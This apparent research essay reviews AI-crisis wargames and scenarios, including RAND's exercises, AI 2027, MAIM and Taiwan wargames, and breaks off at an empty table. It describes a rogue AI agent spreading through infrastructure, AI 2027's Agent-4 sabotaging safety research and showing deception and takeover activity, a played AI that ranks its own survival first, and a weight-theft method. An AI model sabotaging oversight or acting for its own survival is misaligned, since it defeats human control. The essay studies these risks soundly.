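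Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief in first-mover advantage itself threatens American security by driving an all-out race. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. If a country could absorb a rival's breakthrough and recover, its leaders would have less reason to rush when they heard about one. However, leaders convinced that AGI would overcome every defence would still want to act first.

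### An attack without a known author

In Robot Insurgency, the committee meets after a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and US intelligence reports similar attacks around the world. The committee receives no information about who is responsible.

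A week later in the story, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. RAND ran this scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, about a year before companies began disclosing the real AI agent attacks of 2026.

In every run, the participants discussed who the attacker might be, and their advice depended heavily on the answer:

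| Suspected author | Advice in the exercises | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |
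| Unknown | Strengthen cyberdefences, isolate data centres that may be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles | None required |

Participants regarded the main responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close help with a rogue AI agent. Participants called the measures to take while the attacker was unknown "no-regret" options, because these would make sense whoever was responsible.

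Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is therefore a condition for some kinds of escalation. The committee needed to believe that China was responsible for the twenty-six deaths before settling on a military response. But the participants were describing what they would want if China were responsible. The script never confirms that it was, so no group had to decide on mobilisation with the evidence in front of it. If they had, some might have pulled back and others might have gone further than they expected.

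The setting probably affected how seriously participants took each suspect. People at an exercise about AGI have good reason to suspect an AI when robots start killing people. In a real crisis, officials with long experience of Chinese and Russian hacking might well suspect a foreign government much more strongly than the participants did, and spend the first week preparing for the wrong opponent.

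### What it takes to blame someone

Attribution is harder when the attacker is an AI agent, because finding its maker may not settle who is responsible. Participants wanted a reliable way to trace an agent to its origin or owner. They also wanted to know whether an attack was intentional. If a Chinese company built the agent, lost control of it and is trying to stop it, then "China" and "a rogue AI" are both correct answers to who did it, and the advice in the table above is contradictory.

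A simple calculation shows why the government's level of confidence matters so much. Suppose the president has three options, with invented values for how well each would turn out:

| Response | If China did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | +5 | −10 |
| Ask China for help | −5 | +10 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | +1 | +1 |

If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, mobilising is worth

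5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 10,

and asking for help is worth 10 − 15*p*. Asking for help is the best option when *p* is below 60 per cent, and mobilising is best when it is above about 73 per cent. In between, the president does best to wait.

Now suppose an intelligence briefing raises *p* from 65 to 80 per cent. The best option changes from waiting to mobilising, although nobody has attacked again and the death toll is the same. In such a crisis, the trigger would be the briefing rather than the attack that led people to wait for it.

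Some evidence suggests that officials do hesitate in this way. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put US policymakers through wargames about destructive cyberattacks. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding and Dickson, 2025) reports that doubt about the attacker's identity severely hampered a rapid response. Players were slower and more tentative the less certain they were that a government was behind the attack. Attribution was most uncertain in the game about Russia. Harding and Dickson think attackers choose cyber operations partly to cause this confusion.

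Fear of further attacks pushes the other way. In all four runs, the RAND participants asked whether more were coming, and they said that uncertainty about this would make them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action caused disruption of its own. In the example, if the risk of another attack lowers the value of waiting from +1 to −1, waiting is never the best option. The president then needs less proof for a confrontation and should mobilise once *p* passes 67 per cent instead of 73.

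A government can therefore hesitate because it doesn't know who attacked, while feeling pressure to act because it doesn't know what will come next. Harding and Dickson quote a remark that reflects both pressures: "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." In a real crisis, whether the government waits or acts may depend on how soon it expects another attack. Neither set of exercises settles this, because neither team compared otherwise identical groups with different levels of confidence about who attacked.

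Measures to gain time can also be risky. While the attack was unexplained, RAND's participants strongly feared that China or another state would exploit it, and they asked for options to deter this. Moving ships or raising alert levels might do so. But if China had nothing to do with the attack, its government would see American forces preparing shortly after Americans had died, and might conclude that Washington had decided to blame China.

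### Fighting the agent and calling Beijing

Once the designers revealed the attacker, participants in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, which the two governments would set up in advance so that their officials were familiar with the threat. The discovery of an uncontrolled AI pointed towards less conflict between the two countries, as a common threat sometimes did in the early games of Intelligence Rising.

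At the same time, every group wanted to attack the agent. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Participants did not know how best to carry out such attacks, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an agent that had spread so far.

These two aims could conflict, because the agent runs on machines in many countries. If the United States attacked infected computers in China, Chinese officials might have only minutes to decide whether the target was the agent or their own infrastructure. The back channel would be extremely useful then, if it still worked. Participants in one run pointed out that the agent had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they wanted secure communications that did not depend on those networks.

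Participants also struggled with an opponent that made no demands. The agent in the scenario does not communicate, so they had to guess its goals. Much thinking about escalation assumes that the other side wants something and will stop if it gets it or if its losses become too great. Participants wanted experts who could analyse the agent's motives and find a way to communicate with it. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of enemy, to tell forces when and how they could use force against it.

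Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants favoured something like civil defence, in which people might destroy dangerous robots and other connected machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. So a government could lose control of how far the response went, even if the president and the committee were cautious.

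### When there is no rival to punish

In Viral Uplift, the first harm is a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons with the help of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

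The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, a defensive measure that helps no matter who is behind an attack. They disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. These disagreements are probably connected. If only a few groups with laboratories and trained staff can use a model's help, watching those groups may be enough. But if the model lets far more people make a weapon, there are too many to watch, and restricting the model looks better.

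Participants also debated at what point such weapons should lead to escalation and what would deter others from acquiring them. The race to acquire the weapons gives a government someone to threaten, which the accident alone would not. Every group faced both the pandemic and the race, so it is hard to tell which made these questions pressing.

RAND's European exercises involve criminals rather than a hostile state. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them together and ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a Cabinet. They had to deal with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario,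 the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights and anyone can copy, run and alter it. The officials can at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they have no comparable hold over copies of the new model. For a defender, this resembles weight theft on a vast scale, because destroying one data centre would leave the copies held elsewhere.

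The officials in all three countries had trouble deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem that had grown, and they debated this instead of responding. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree in advance on "escalation thresholds" for treating an incident as a national crisis (not for using more force). Such thresholds could save hours, but they might also commit a government to an emergency response while the facts were still unclear, particularly if the threshold was a simple count of attacks.

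Acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward too, because ministers would have to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and would damage a company they considered a strategic asset. They also depended on the developer's own assessment of the risks, because they had no trustworthy way to make an independent one. The committee in Two Moonshots also had to judge an urgent claim by a company with a large stake in the answer, in its case the American company that claimed AGI.

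The European officials discussed stronger defences and how widely to share intelligence, including whether to share it with potential adversaries. The difference from Robot Insurgency doesn't show that Europeans are more restrained than Americans, because the two groups faced different crises. The European scenario involved criminals rather than a possible Chinese attack, and its opening briefing included no mass killing.

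### No one answers for China

All the players in the documented format advise one government. Experienced officials may imagine a Chinese response quite well, but nobody plays China, so no opposing player can surprise them. No Chinese team mobilises in return when a participant recommends mobilising in the Taiwan Strait, and none rejects a proposed AI agreement or demands something in exchange. This makes both aggressive and cooperative advice easier to give than it should be.

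The script makes the problem worse because it stays the same whatever the group advises. A group that had recommended moving against China in the first turn of Robot Insurgency would learn in the second that AI agents were responsible for the attack. The facilitator would invite participants to reconsider, but they would not have to face the consequences of a military confrontation they had helped to start. The format does not meet Peter Perla's definition of a wargame, in which players' decisions change the course of events, and is better understood as a structured discussion of two briefings.

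The players only make recommendations, but this is less of a weakness than it may appear, because the real Principals Committee also advises the president, often with poor information and little time. But real advisers know that a president may follow their advice within the hour, and that they could share the blame for a war. Participants in a two-hour exercise carry no such responsibility. Some may speak more boldly as a result, while others may give the respectable answer in front of senior colleagues. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

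The staff options also influence the discussion. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the scenario already has the US government considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options against states that may be involved, so it is not surprising that participants discussed both. A committee with no prepared options might have thought of other responses, or taken much longer to consider force.

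Every run of a scenario uses essentially the same injects, although the team made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its staff options as it gained experience. No group receives the briefing without the attack, and no group is told that China was responsible. Comparing the two turns does not isolate the effect of knowing who attacked, because by the second turn a week has also passed and the agents are seizing factories. The participants' new interest in working with China could come from any of these changes, although their comments in the first turn suggest that learning the attacker's identity is the most likely reason.

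### The people in the room

Smith and colleagues publish a breakdown of the players in Robot Insurgency, which few reports on such exercises offer. The first two columns count current and former officials together:

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
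| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Every player in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Many exercises use analysts in place of officials, so a clear difference between these two groups' advice would have been one of the more interesting results. The published findings combine the runs and note when a point came up in one, two or all of them, but do not identify which runs.

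Agreement across all four runs is encouraging, since groups with such different members were less likely to share the same blind spots. But most participants were people RAND had identified as working on AI or national security, or people its contacts had recommended. Four groups are also too few to show how often real committees would reach the same view. War on the Rocks describes small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables as normal in wargaming.

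The record also depends on RAND's note-takers, who listen for important issues, abilities that participants wish the government had, and "playbooks", or prepared plans of action. They record what the discussion implies as well as what people say. This is a sensible way to capture two hours of conversation, but it works better for recording a missing plan than a remark that no new plan was necessary.

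### Finding the missing plans

Girven describes the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the format suits preparedness much better than forecasting. With the right people present, one run may be enough to reveal that nobody knows which power plants to disconnect first, but researchers would need many comparable runs to estimate how often a cyberattack leads to war.

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure before the attack reached them. They then realised that they did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with the companies that owned the systems. For lack of anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also could not estimate the social and economic damage their proposed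 emergency measures would cause.

These gaps could lead to escalation because a president who can't safely shut down a compromised power system, and doesn't know whether another attack is coming, may feel pressure to hit a suspected attacker instead. Better defences and backups would give the government something useful to do while it investigates. I infer this from the participants' reasoning, and RAND has not measured it. Even so, someone who doubts every detail of the robot scenario would still have a good reason to prepare.

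The strength of such findings depends on who reports the gap, because a former deputy secretary who says no plan exists is a better witness than a junior analyst who never had access to the government's plans. But even officials may not know what another agency has prepared, and those who know of a secret plan might not mention it to outsiders. RAND's lists are therefore best read as questions for the responsible agencies to answer.

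The format is less useful for deciding what to build first. Robot Insurgency listed seven main capabilities and five playbooks, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, a plan to keep AI research going during a cyberattack, and weapons against rogue agents. Participants did not have to fund any of them or give one up to get another. Viral Uplift did identify surveillance as the highest priority, though it is easier to prefer surveillance in a discussion than to fund it.

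Girven also calls the series a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI under deep uncertainty. The disagreements in Two Moonshots partly support this claim. They show which beliefs people appeal to when they recommend confrontation or cooperation, and a government could usefully study those beliefs before a crisis. They are weaker evidence of how common each belief is among decision-makers, and weaker still of what a president would do after hearing both sides.

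RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency would make the exercises more informative about what causes participants to give the advice they do. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or in which the government has already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. These changes would move the series from system exploration towards alternative conditions in Elizabeth Bartels's scheme. If groups with quick attribution gave different advice about China from similar groups without it, RAND would have direct evidence on whether knowing the attacker makes a committee more restrained or more willing to strike.

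## AI 2027 and other published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of an AI race between the United States and China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, rather than players, decide how each government responds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the story. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it livelier. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, from Agent-1 to Agent-4, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up.

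AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 and continues period by period to an ending, with each period written by asking what would happen next. The draft was scrapped and restarted many times. AI 2027 says it was not written to reach any particular ending. Readers can test the reasons it gives for each government's reaction.

### China copies Agent-2

In AI 2027, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. Chinese intelligence regularly picks up research secrets. Copying the model weights is much harder, because they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server, and the spies may get only one chance before OpenBrain notices and tightens its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to get in.

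In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model from OpenBrain. That month, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US officials, who are most interested in its hacking skills. China's leaders also see how important the model is and order the theft. In the online edition's technical account, the thieves use an insider's access to about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 per cent of the model from each, finishing in under two hours but going slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic.

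An AI agent monitoring the network spots the transfer anyway, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team to prevent another theft. He also authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

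The theft is a trigger because the president responds by ordering sabotage, which he had not done before. But AI 2027 leaves out the hardest part of his decision, which is identifying the attacker. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable, whereas RAND's participants in Robot Insurgency were unsure who the attacker was. If the president's agencies had needed two months to rule out a criminal gang, DeepCent would already have been running the model by then, and sabotage might have looked pointless.

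*AI 2027* describes no Chinese reply to the cyberattacks, and the theft has its largest effect much later. In August, DeepCent is still working at half OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips, but the stolen model has helped keep it only two months behind. In September, OpenBrain's leaders cite that gap as a reason to keep using a model that may be working against them. Alexander's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* likewise says that the theft keeps China near parity and that the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

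That link is plausible but uncertain. AI 2027 also gives OpenBrain American competitors that are three to nine months behind, so the company might well have refused to stop even if China had never stolen anything.

### Automation alarms governments gradually

Kokotajlo and colleagues track automation with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The figure excludes gains from buying more computers, which the authors think account for about half of current AI progress.

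| Date in the story | Multiplier | What the US government does around then |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Later in the year, the Defense Department starts hiring OpenBrain directly |
| January 2027 | 3 | In February, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities |
| March 2027 | 4 | In May, the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably close but disagree about what it means |
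| June 2027 | 10 | In July, the president sides with OpenBrain when its American rivals ask for rules to slow it down |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House tightens chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres |

The most obvious automation milestone comes in March, when Agent-3 can do any coding job better than OpenBrain's best engineer. The company keeps this secret, so there is no public reaction. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Investors rush in, hiring of new programmers nearly stops, and the public dislikes the company more than ever. No government threatens another over the announcement, although a similar claim by an American company was an inject in RAND's Two Moonshots.

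In AI 2027, the White House begins planning for war in August, although no particular event has prompted it. AI 2027 explains that officials could dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of good assistants, but could not dismiss what they had seen over the previous few months. This is an exception to the idea that gradual progress needs a specific event to turn it into a crisis, because a leader can come to find the situation frightening without one.

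In AI 2027, China learns about Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy in OpenBrain. By then, AI has made algorithmic progress 25 times faster in the US and 10 times faster in China, so the gap grows each month by 15 months of research at the ordinary pace. The Chinese leadership discusses emergency plans with more urgency than Washington does, which seems right given how quickly the gap is growing. Because China's knowledge comes from espionage, better security at OpenBrain might have left its leaders calmer, or might have led them to imagine something worse.

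### Taiwan, and plans to bomb data centres

In mid-2026, months before the theft of the weights, some members of the Chinese leadership raise the idea of blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the West's advantage in chips. The leadership returns to the subject in August 2027, when American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, China holds 10 per cent, and TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. Hawks want action against Taiwan, while others would rather try to steal the weights again, perhaps by sending people into a data centre.

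In AI 2027, China does not invade Taiwan in the months before the story splits into its two endings. Losing TSMC would stop deliveries of new chips but leave OpenBrain's existing data centres running, so the invasion the hawks want would probably take effect too slowly to help if the decisive system is only four months away.

The destruction of TSMC has a much greater effect in a scenario with a longer timetable. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, it sets back both countries. Each rushes to build a huge chip plant, but even the most optimistic projections put completion more than four years away, and computing power is strictly limited until then. In games of Intelligence Rising, losing Taiwan's plants also slowed AI progress but never stopped it. A war over Taiwan can therefore halt an AI race for several years or hardly affect it, depending mainly on how close the race is to finishing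 in that scenario.

In AI 2027, American officials are the first to discuss strikes. If America's lead is threatened, the White House could seize other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. As a last resort, it could bomb China's data centres. The president's officials also consider an arms control treaty, but they prefer to extend America's lead and rebuff China's approaches.

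In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, another post on his blog, Alexander gives the runner-up the same motive to strike as in Intelligence Rising. A country set to reach superintelligence three months after its rival might "flip the gameboard", perhaps by attacking American data centres, or it might seek a deal. AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario claims more generally that the race ends in war, a deal, or the "effective surrender" of whoever is behind.

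A theft affects these two motives in opposite directions. It gives the leader more reason to bomb because the rival is now closer, but it makes a desperate attack less attractive to the runner-up, who can now hope to catch up. Beijing might therefore be more dangerous after a failed theft than after a successful one. The authors don't pursue this possibility, which would be worth testing in a game.

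AI 2027 has two published endings, "Race" and "Slowdown", and neither is a war between the United States and China. In "Race", the US government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the military and the economy, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In "Slowdown", the Americans build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, and it bargains with China's AI, which by then has its own goals.

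### The leak

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that the company's Agent-4 model is working against them. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Tools for inspecting its internal activity also detect frequent activity related to deception and AI takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but the researchers write a memo arguing that the combination is worrying, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to The New York Times.

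Almost everyone except the two militaries reacts. Congress subpoenas the administration and OpenBrain. America's allies discover that Washington had shown them only obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and India, Israel, Russia and China join their demand for a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain because the AI may be out of control, the company is becoming too powerful, and voters are angry about jobs.

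The leak leads the US government to pressure an American company. Abroad, it leads both rivals and allies to demand a pause, somewhat as the discovery of an uncontrolled agent made RAND's participants want to call Beijing. China may want a pause mainly because it is losing, and its propaganda bots are also inflaming American opinion, but a government could still use the shared demand to open talks.

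The committee now has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that a pause would give up the lead unless the United States sabotages the Chinese project, probably with strikes, or quickly negotiates a treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. Caution about AI safety could therefore lead to an attack, since a government that wants to slow down may first want to make sure its rival does too.

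Both endings follow from the same leak, so the leak can't explain why they differ. The authors wrote "Race" first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote "Slowdown" by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point, and they say it is not a recommendation. The two endings therefore shouldn't be read as equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and calls "Race" the only realistic path in the scenario and "Slowdown" an exercise in hope.

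### The exercise that starts inside the story

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It says the exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions of AI, and gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. It doesn't trace particular events in the scenario to particular exercises.

AI Futures Project also runs the exercise for others. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people, and has drawn researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy.

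In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. One participant played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, whose abilities grew at the pace set by AI 2027 regardless of what the players did. A dice roll determined the AI's values, which required Adler to put the AI's survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

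The AI Futures Project had run the exercise more than 30 times when it described the results. Every run included cyberattacks, some included invasions of Taiwan, and a few included a third world war. Most ended with superintelligence. If these runs include the 25 or so that informed AI 2027, as seems likely, most of the results were already known when the scenario was written, so they are not a separate check on it.

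The bigger problem is that a group playing this exercise cannot disagree with much of the story. Some elements are fixed before the players sit down, and others depend on their choices:

| Element | How it enters the exercise | What the runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Part of the starting situation | How players behave after a theft, but not how likely one is |
| Speed of AI progress | Fixed at the scenario's pace | How players cope with that pace |
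| The AI's values | A dice roll in Adler's session | How players deal with a good or bad result |
| Cyberattacks | Developments during play | That they are normal in this situation, but not that the theft caused them |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Developments during play | That some groups go this far |
| World war | Developments during play | That a few groups fail to stop |

The first three rows are circular because the designers wrote the theft into the exercise. A participant who leaves convinced that China will steal a model has learned what the designers believe. Cyberattacks are harder to judge because every run opens with the theft.

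The invasions of Taiwan and the world wars are more informative, because neither is in the part of the story that players start from. Groups that were simply acting out AI 2027 would have discussed invading Taiwan without doing it, but some groups did invade. Players facing the same crisis were sometimes more violent than AI 2027 describes, which suggests that the story may be one of the more peaceful outcomes its own exercise produces.

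The difference may also arise because China starts the exercise closer to the United States. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February, one generation before the superhuman coder, and DeepCent is still using it in August. In the exercise, as the organisers describe it, China has the weights of the superhuman coder, so the American players have more reason to feel that their lead is disappearing.

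The organisers start in April 2027 because, they say, it is the last point at which their scenario feels close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene strongly before then, and that no company will have security good enough to stop China. Starting there also lets players spend a four-hour session on the most dramatic decisions. But the results can't be read as a forecast, because every run assumes a starting situation that may never arise. Suppose that "a few" world wars means three in 30 runs, or 10 per cent, and that the starting situation has a 30 per cent chance of arising. Those runs would then add only 3 percentage points to the risk of war. The 10 per cent is also uncertain, because three in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 27 per cent.

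A better test would take little extra work, since the exercise already exists. Half the groups could start in January 2027, before the theft, and let the Chinese team decide whether to attempt it. The organisers could also ask players whether they had read AI 2027 and compare those who had with those who hadn't. If Taiwan fell equally often in all these groups, the starting theft would matter much less than it appears to.

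### Other scenarios, other triggers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) place the trigger earlier than a theft, at a state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage such a project before it succeeds. The steps escalate from espionage through sabotage to strikes on data centres.

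In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a model so that China can use it, whereas a state following MAIM would spy to find out when its rival is getting too close to AI dominance. The same break-in could serve either purpose, so an American president who found Chinese hackers in OpenBrain's network would have trouble telling whether they were stealing a model or preparing for sabotage.

MAIM also depends on both sides agreeing about what counts as a bid for dominance. In AI 2027 the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 50 over less than two years, and no month is obviously the right one for China to act. Washington may see early sabotage as an unprovoked attack, but if China waits for certainty, the sabotage may come too late.

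Citing MAIM, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest in *AI National Security Scenarios* that rival powers consider agreeing on procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". These would be meant to prevent sudden or accidental escalation, since a government that expects a certain kind of sabotage is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Such an agreement would be strange because each side would be accepting some attacks on its most valuable projects.

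Their report comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible worlds in 2030:

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
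|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today, and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below AGI | Economic upheaval and a gradual loss of human decision-making |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | "Hyperwar", a war that AI enables or triggers |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
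| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence out of control | Human extinction |

The organisers built these scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the front. In the scenarios, the danger of war comes from having several evenly matched powers, and it doesn't require a theft, an announcement or any other event. This is closer to how many historians and political scientists think about war, because they treat the incident as less important than the rivalry behind it. It is also less useful to an official who wants to know how to respond to a theft.

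If a criminal gang rather than a foreign government stole OpenBrain's weights, the US government would have no reason to sabotage DeepCent, and the Chinese government might be just as keen to get the copy off the market. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, gives policymakers guiding questions on law enforcement, finance and diplomacy as well as military action. After a criminal theft, police work and freezing bank accounts would be sensible first steps. The theft would become a confrontation between states if the gang sold the model to one of them, or if American officials wrongly assumed that the gang already worked for China.

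Planners can use such cases without deciding which is most likely. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that a government building AGI should have a team with detailed response plans for crises including theft of model weights, an adversary's AGI and threats of military action. She treats theft and military threats separately, and planners probably should too, since either could happen without the other.

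The number of scenarios that include a trigger is a poor guide to its importance, because scenario writers read each other's work. The "Optimistic" timeline uses the company names OpenBrain and DeepCent from AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, informally consulted existing projects such as AI 2027 while writing its own scenarios. The AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, which encourages people to disagree but also to start from the same story.

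Some of the new versions change the assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, because the real race at the start of 2026 seemed to have several leaders. A spy could then steal from the worst-guarded of the three companies and lose only a month of progress. OpenBrain could also no longer argue that a pause would hand the lead to China, since two American companies would pass it first.

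### What the authors claim for their story

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, but also that "much of this is guesswork" and that their forecast is substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The theft, the strike plans and the leak all take place after 2026. The Ottawa workshop's organisers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, instead ask readers to set aside the question of what is most likely and consider what they would do if an extreme scenario occurred.

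Readers often took the title of AI 2027 as the date its authors expected AGI. According to a November 2025 note on the website, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would still be a 75 per cent chance of AGI arriving after it. By July 2025, the team had moved its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

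The pace of AI progress matters as much as the date. AI 2027 describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year, but treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. If it took five years, the two countries could negotiate a treaty, change governments and build new chip plants, and a theft in the first spring might hardly matter by the end. If it took ten weeks, the US government might still be arguing about who carried out the theft when the race ended.

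On a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories. Such stories are useful because their details expose problems that a general warning can hide, such as the warning that China might steal a model and the United States might retaliate. To write that scene, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to work out what the United States could actually damage, and they concluded that China would already have disconnected its main site. A government could act on that today by checking whether the cyber retaliation it threatens would work.

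A vivid chain of events tends to feel likelier than it is. *AI 2027* cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a reason to trust its forecast. According to *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario foresaw chip export controls, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in written steps, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is impressive on technology and industry, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a president would answer a theft with sabotage, which depends on the person, the advisers and what other problems they face at the time.

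AI 2027 places the theft of a leading model in February 2027, so some of its predictions can be checked by date. Its predictions about reactions to the theft are harder to check. If no one steals a leading model that month, the prediction of the theft will be wrong, but we still won't know whether a theft would lead to cyberattacks and a military build-up around Taiwan.

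## Taiwan wargames and who decides that fighting starts

Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising sometimes invade it, and China's leaders in AI 2027 consider doing so. Military analysts have studied a war over the island in far more detail, including how many missiles a warship can shoot down before it runs out of interceptors. But in most of their wargames, the designers start the fighting and the players decide only how it continues, so these games offer little evidence about what would start a war.

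The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published three sets of games. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) studied an invasion, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) added nuclear weapons, and *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) studied a blockade. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan held an invasion game in January 2023. It later worked with Taiwan's Prospect Foundation on the exercise described in the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Nuclear Escalation Control in a Taiwan Strait Crisis*. In June 2025, retired officers met in Taipei to play through a war set in 2030.

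| Exercise | How it opens | Runs | Who decides what China does next |
|---|---|---|---|
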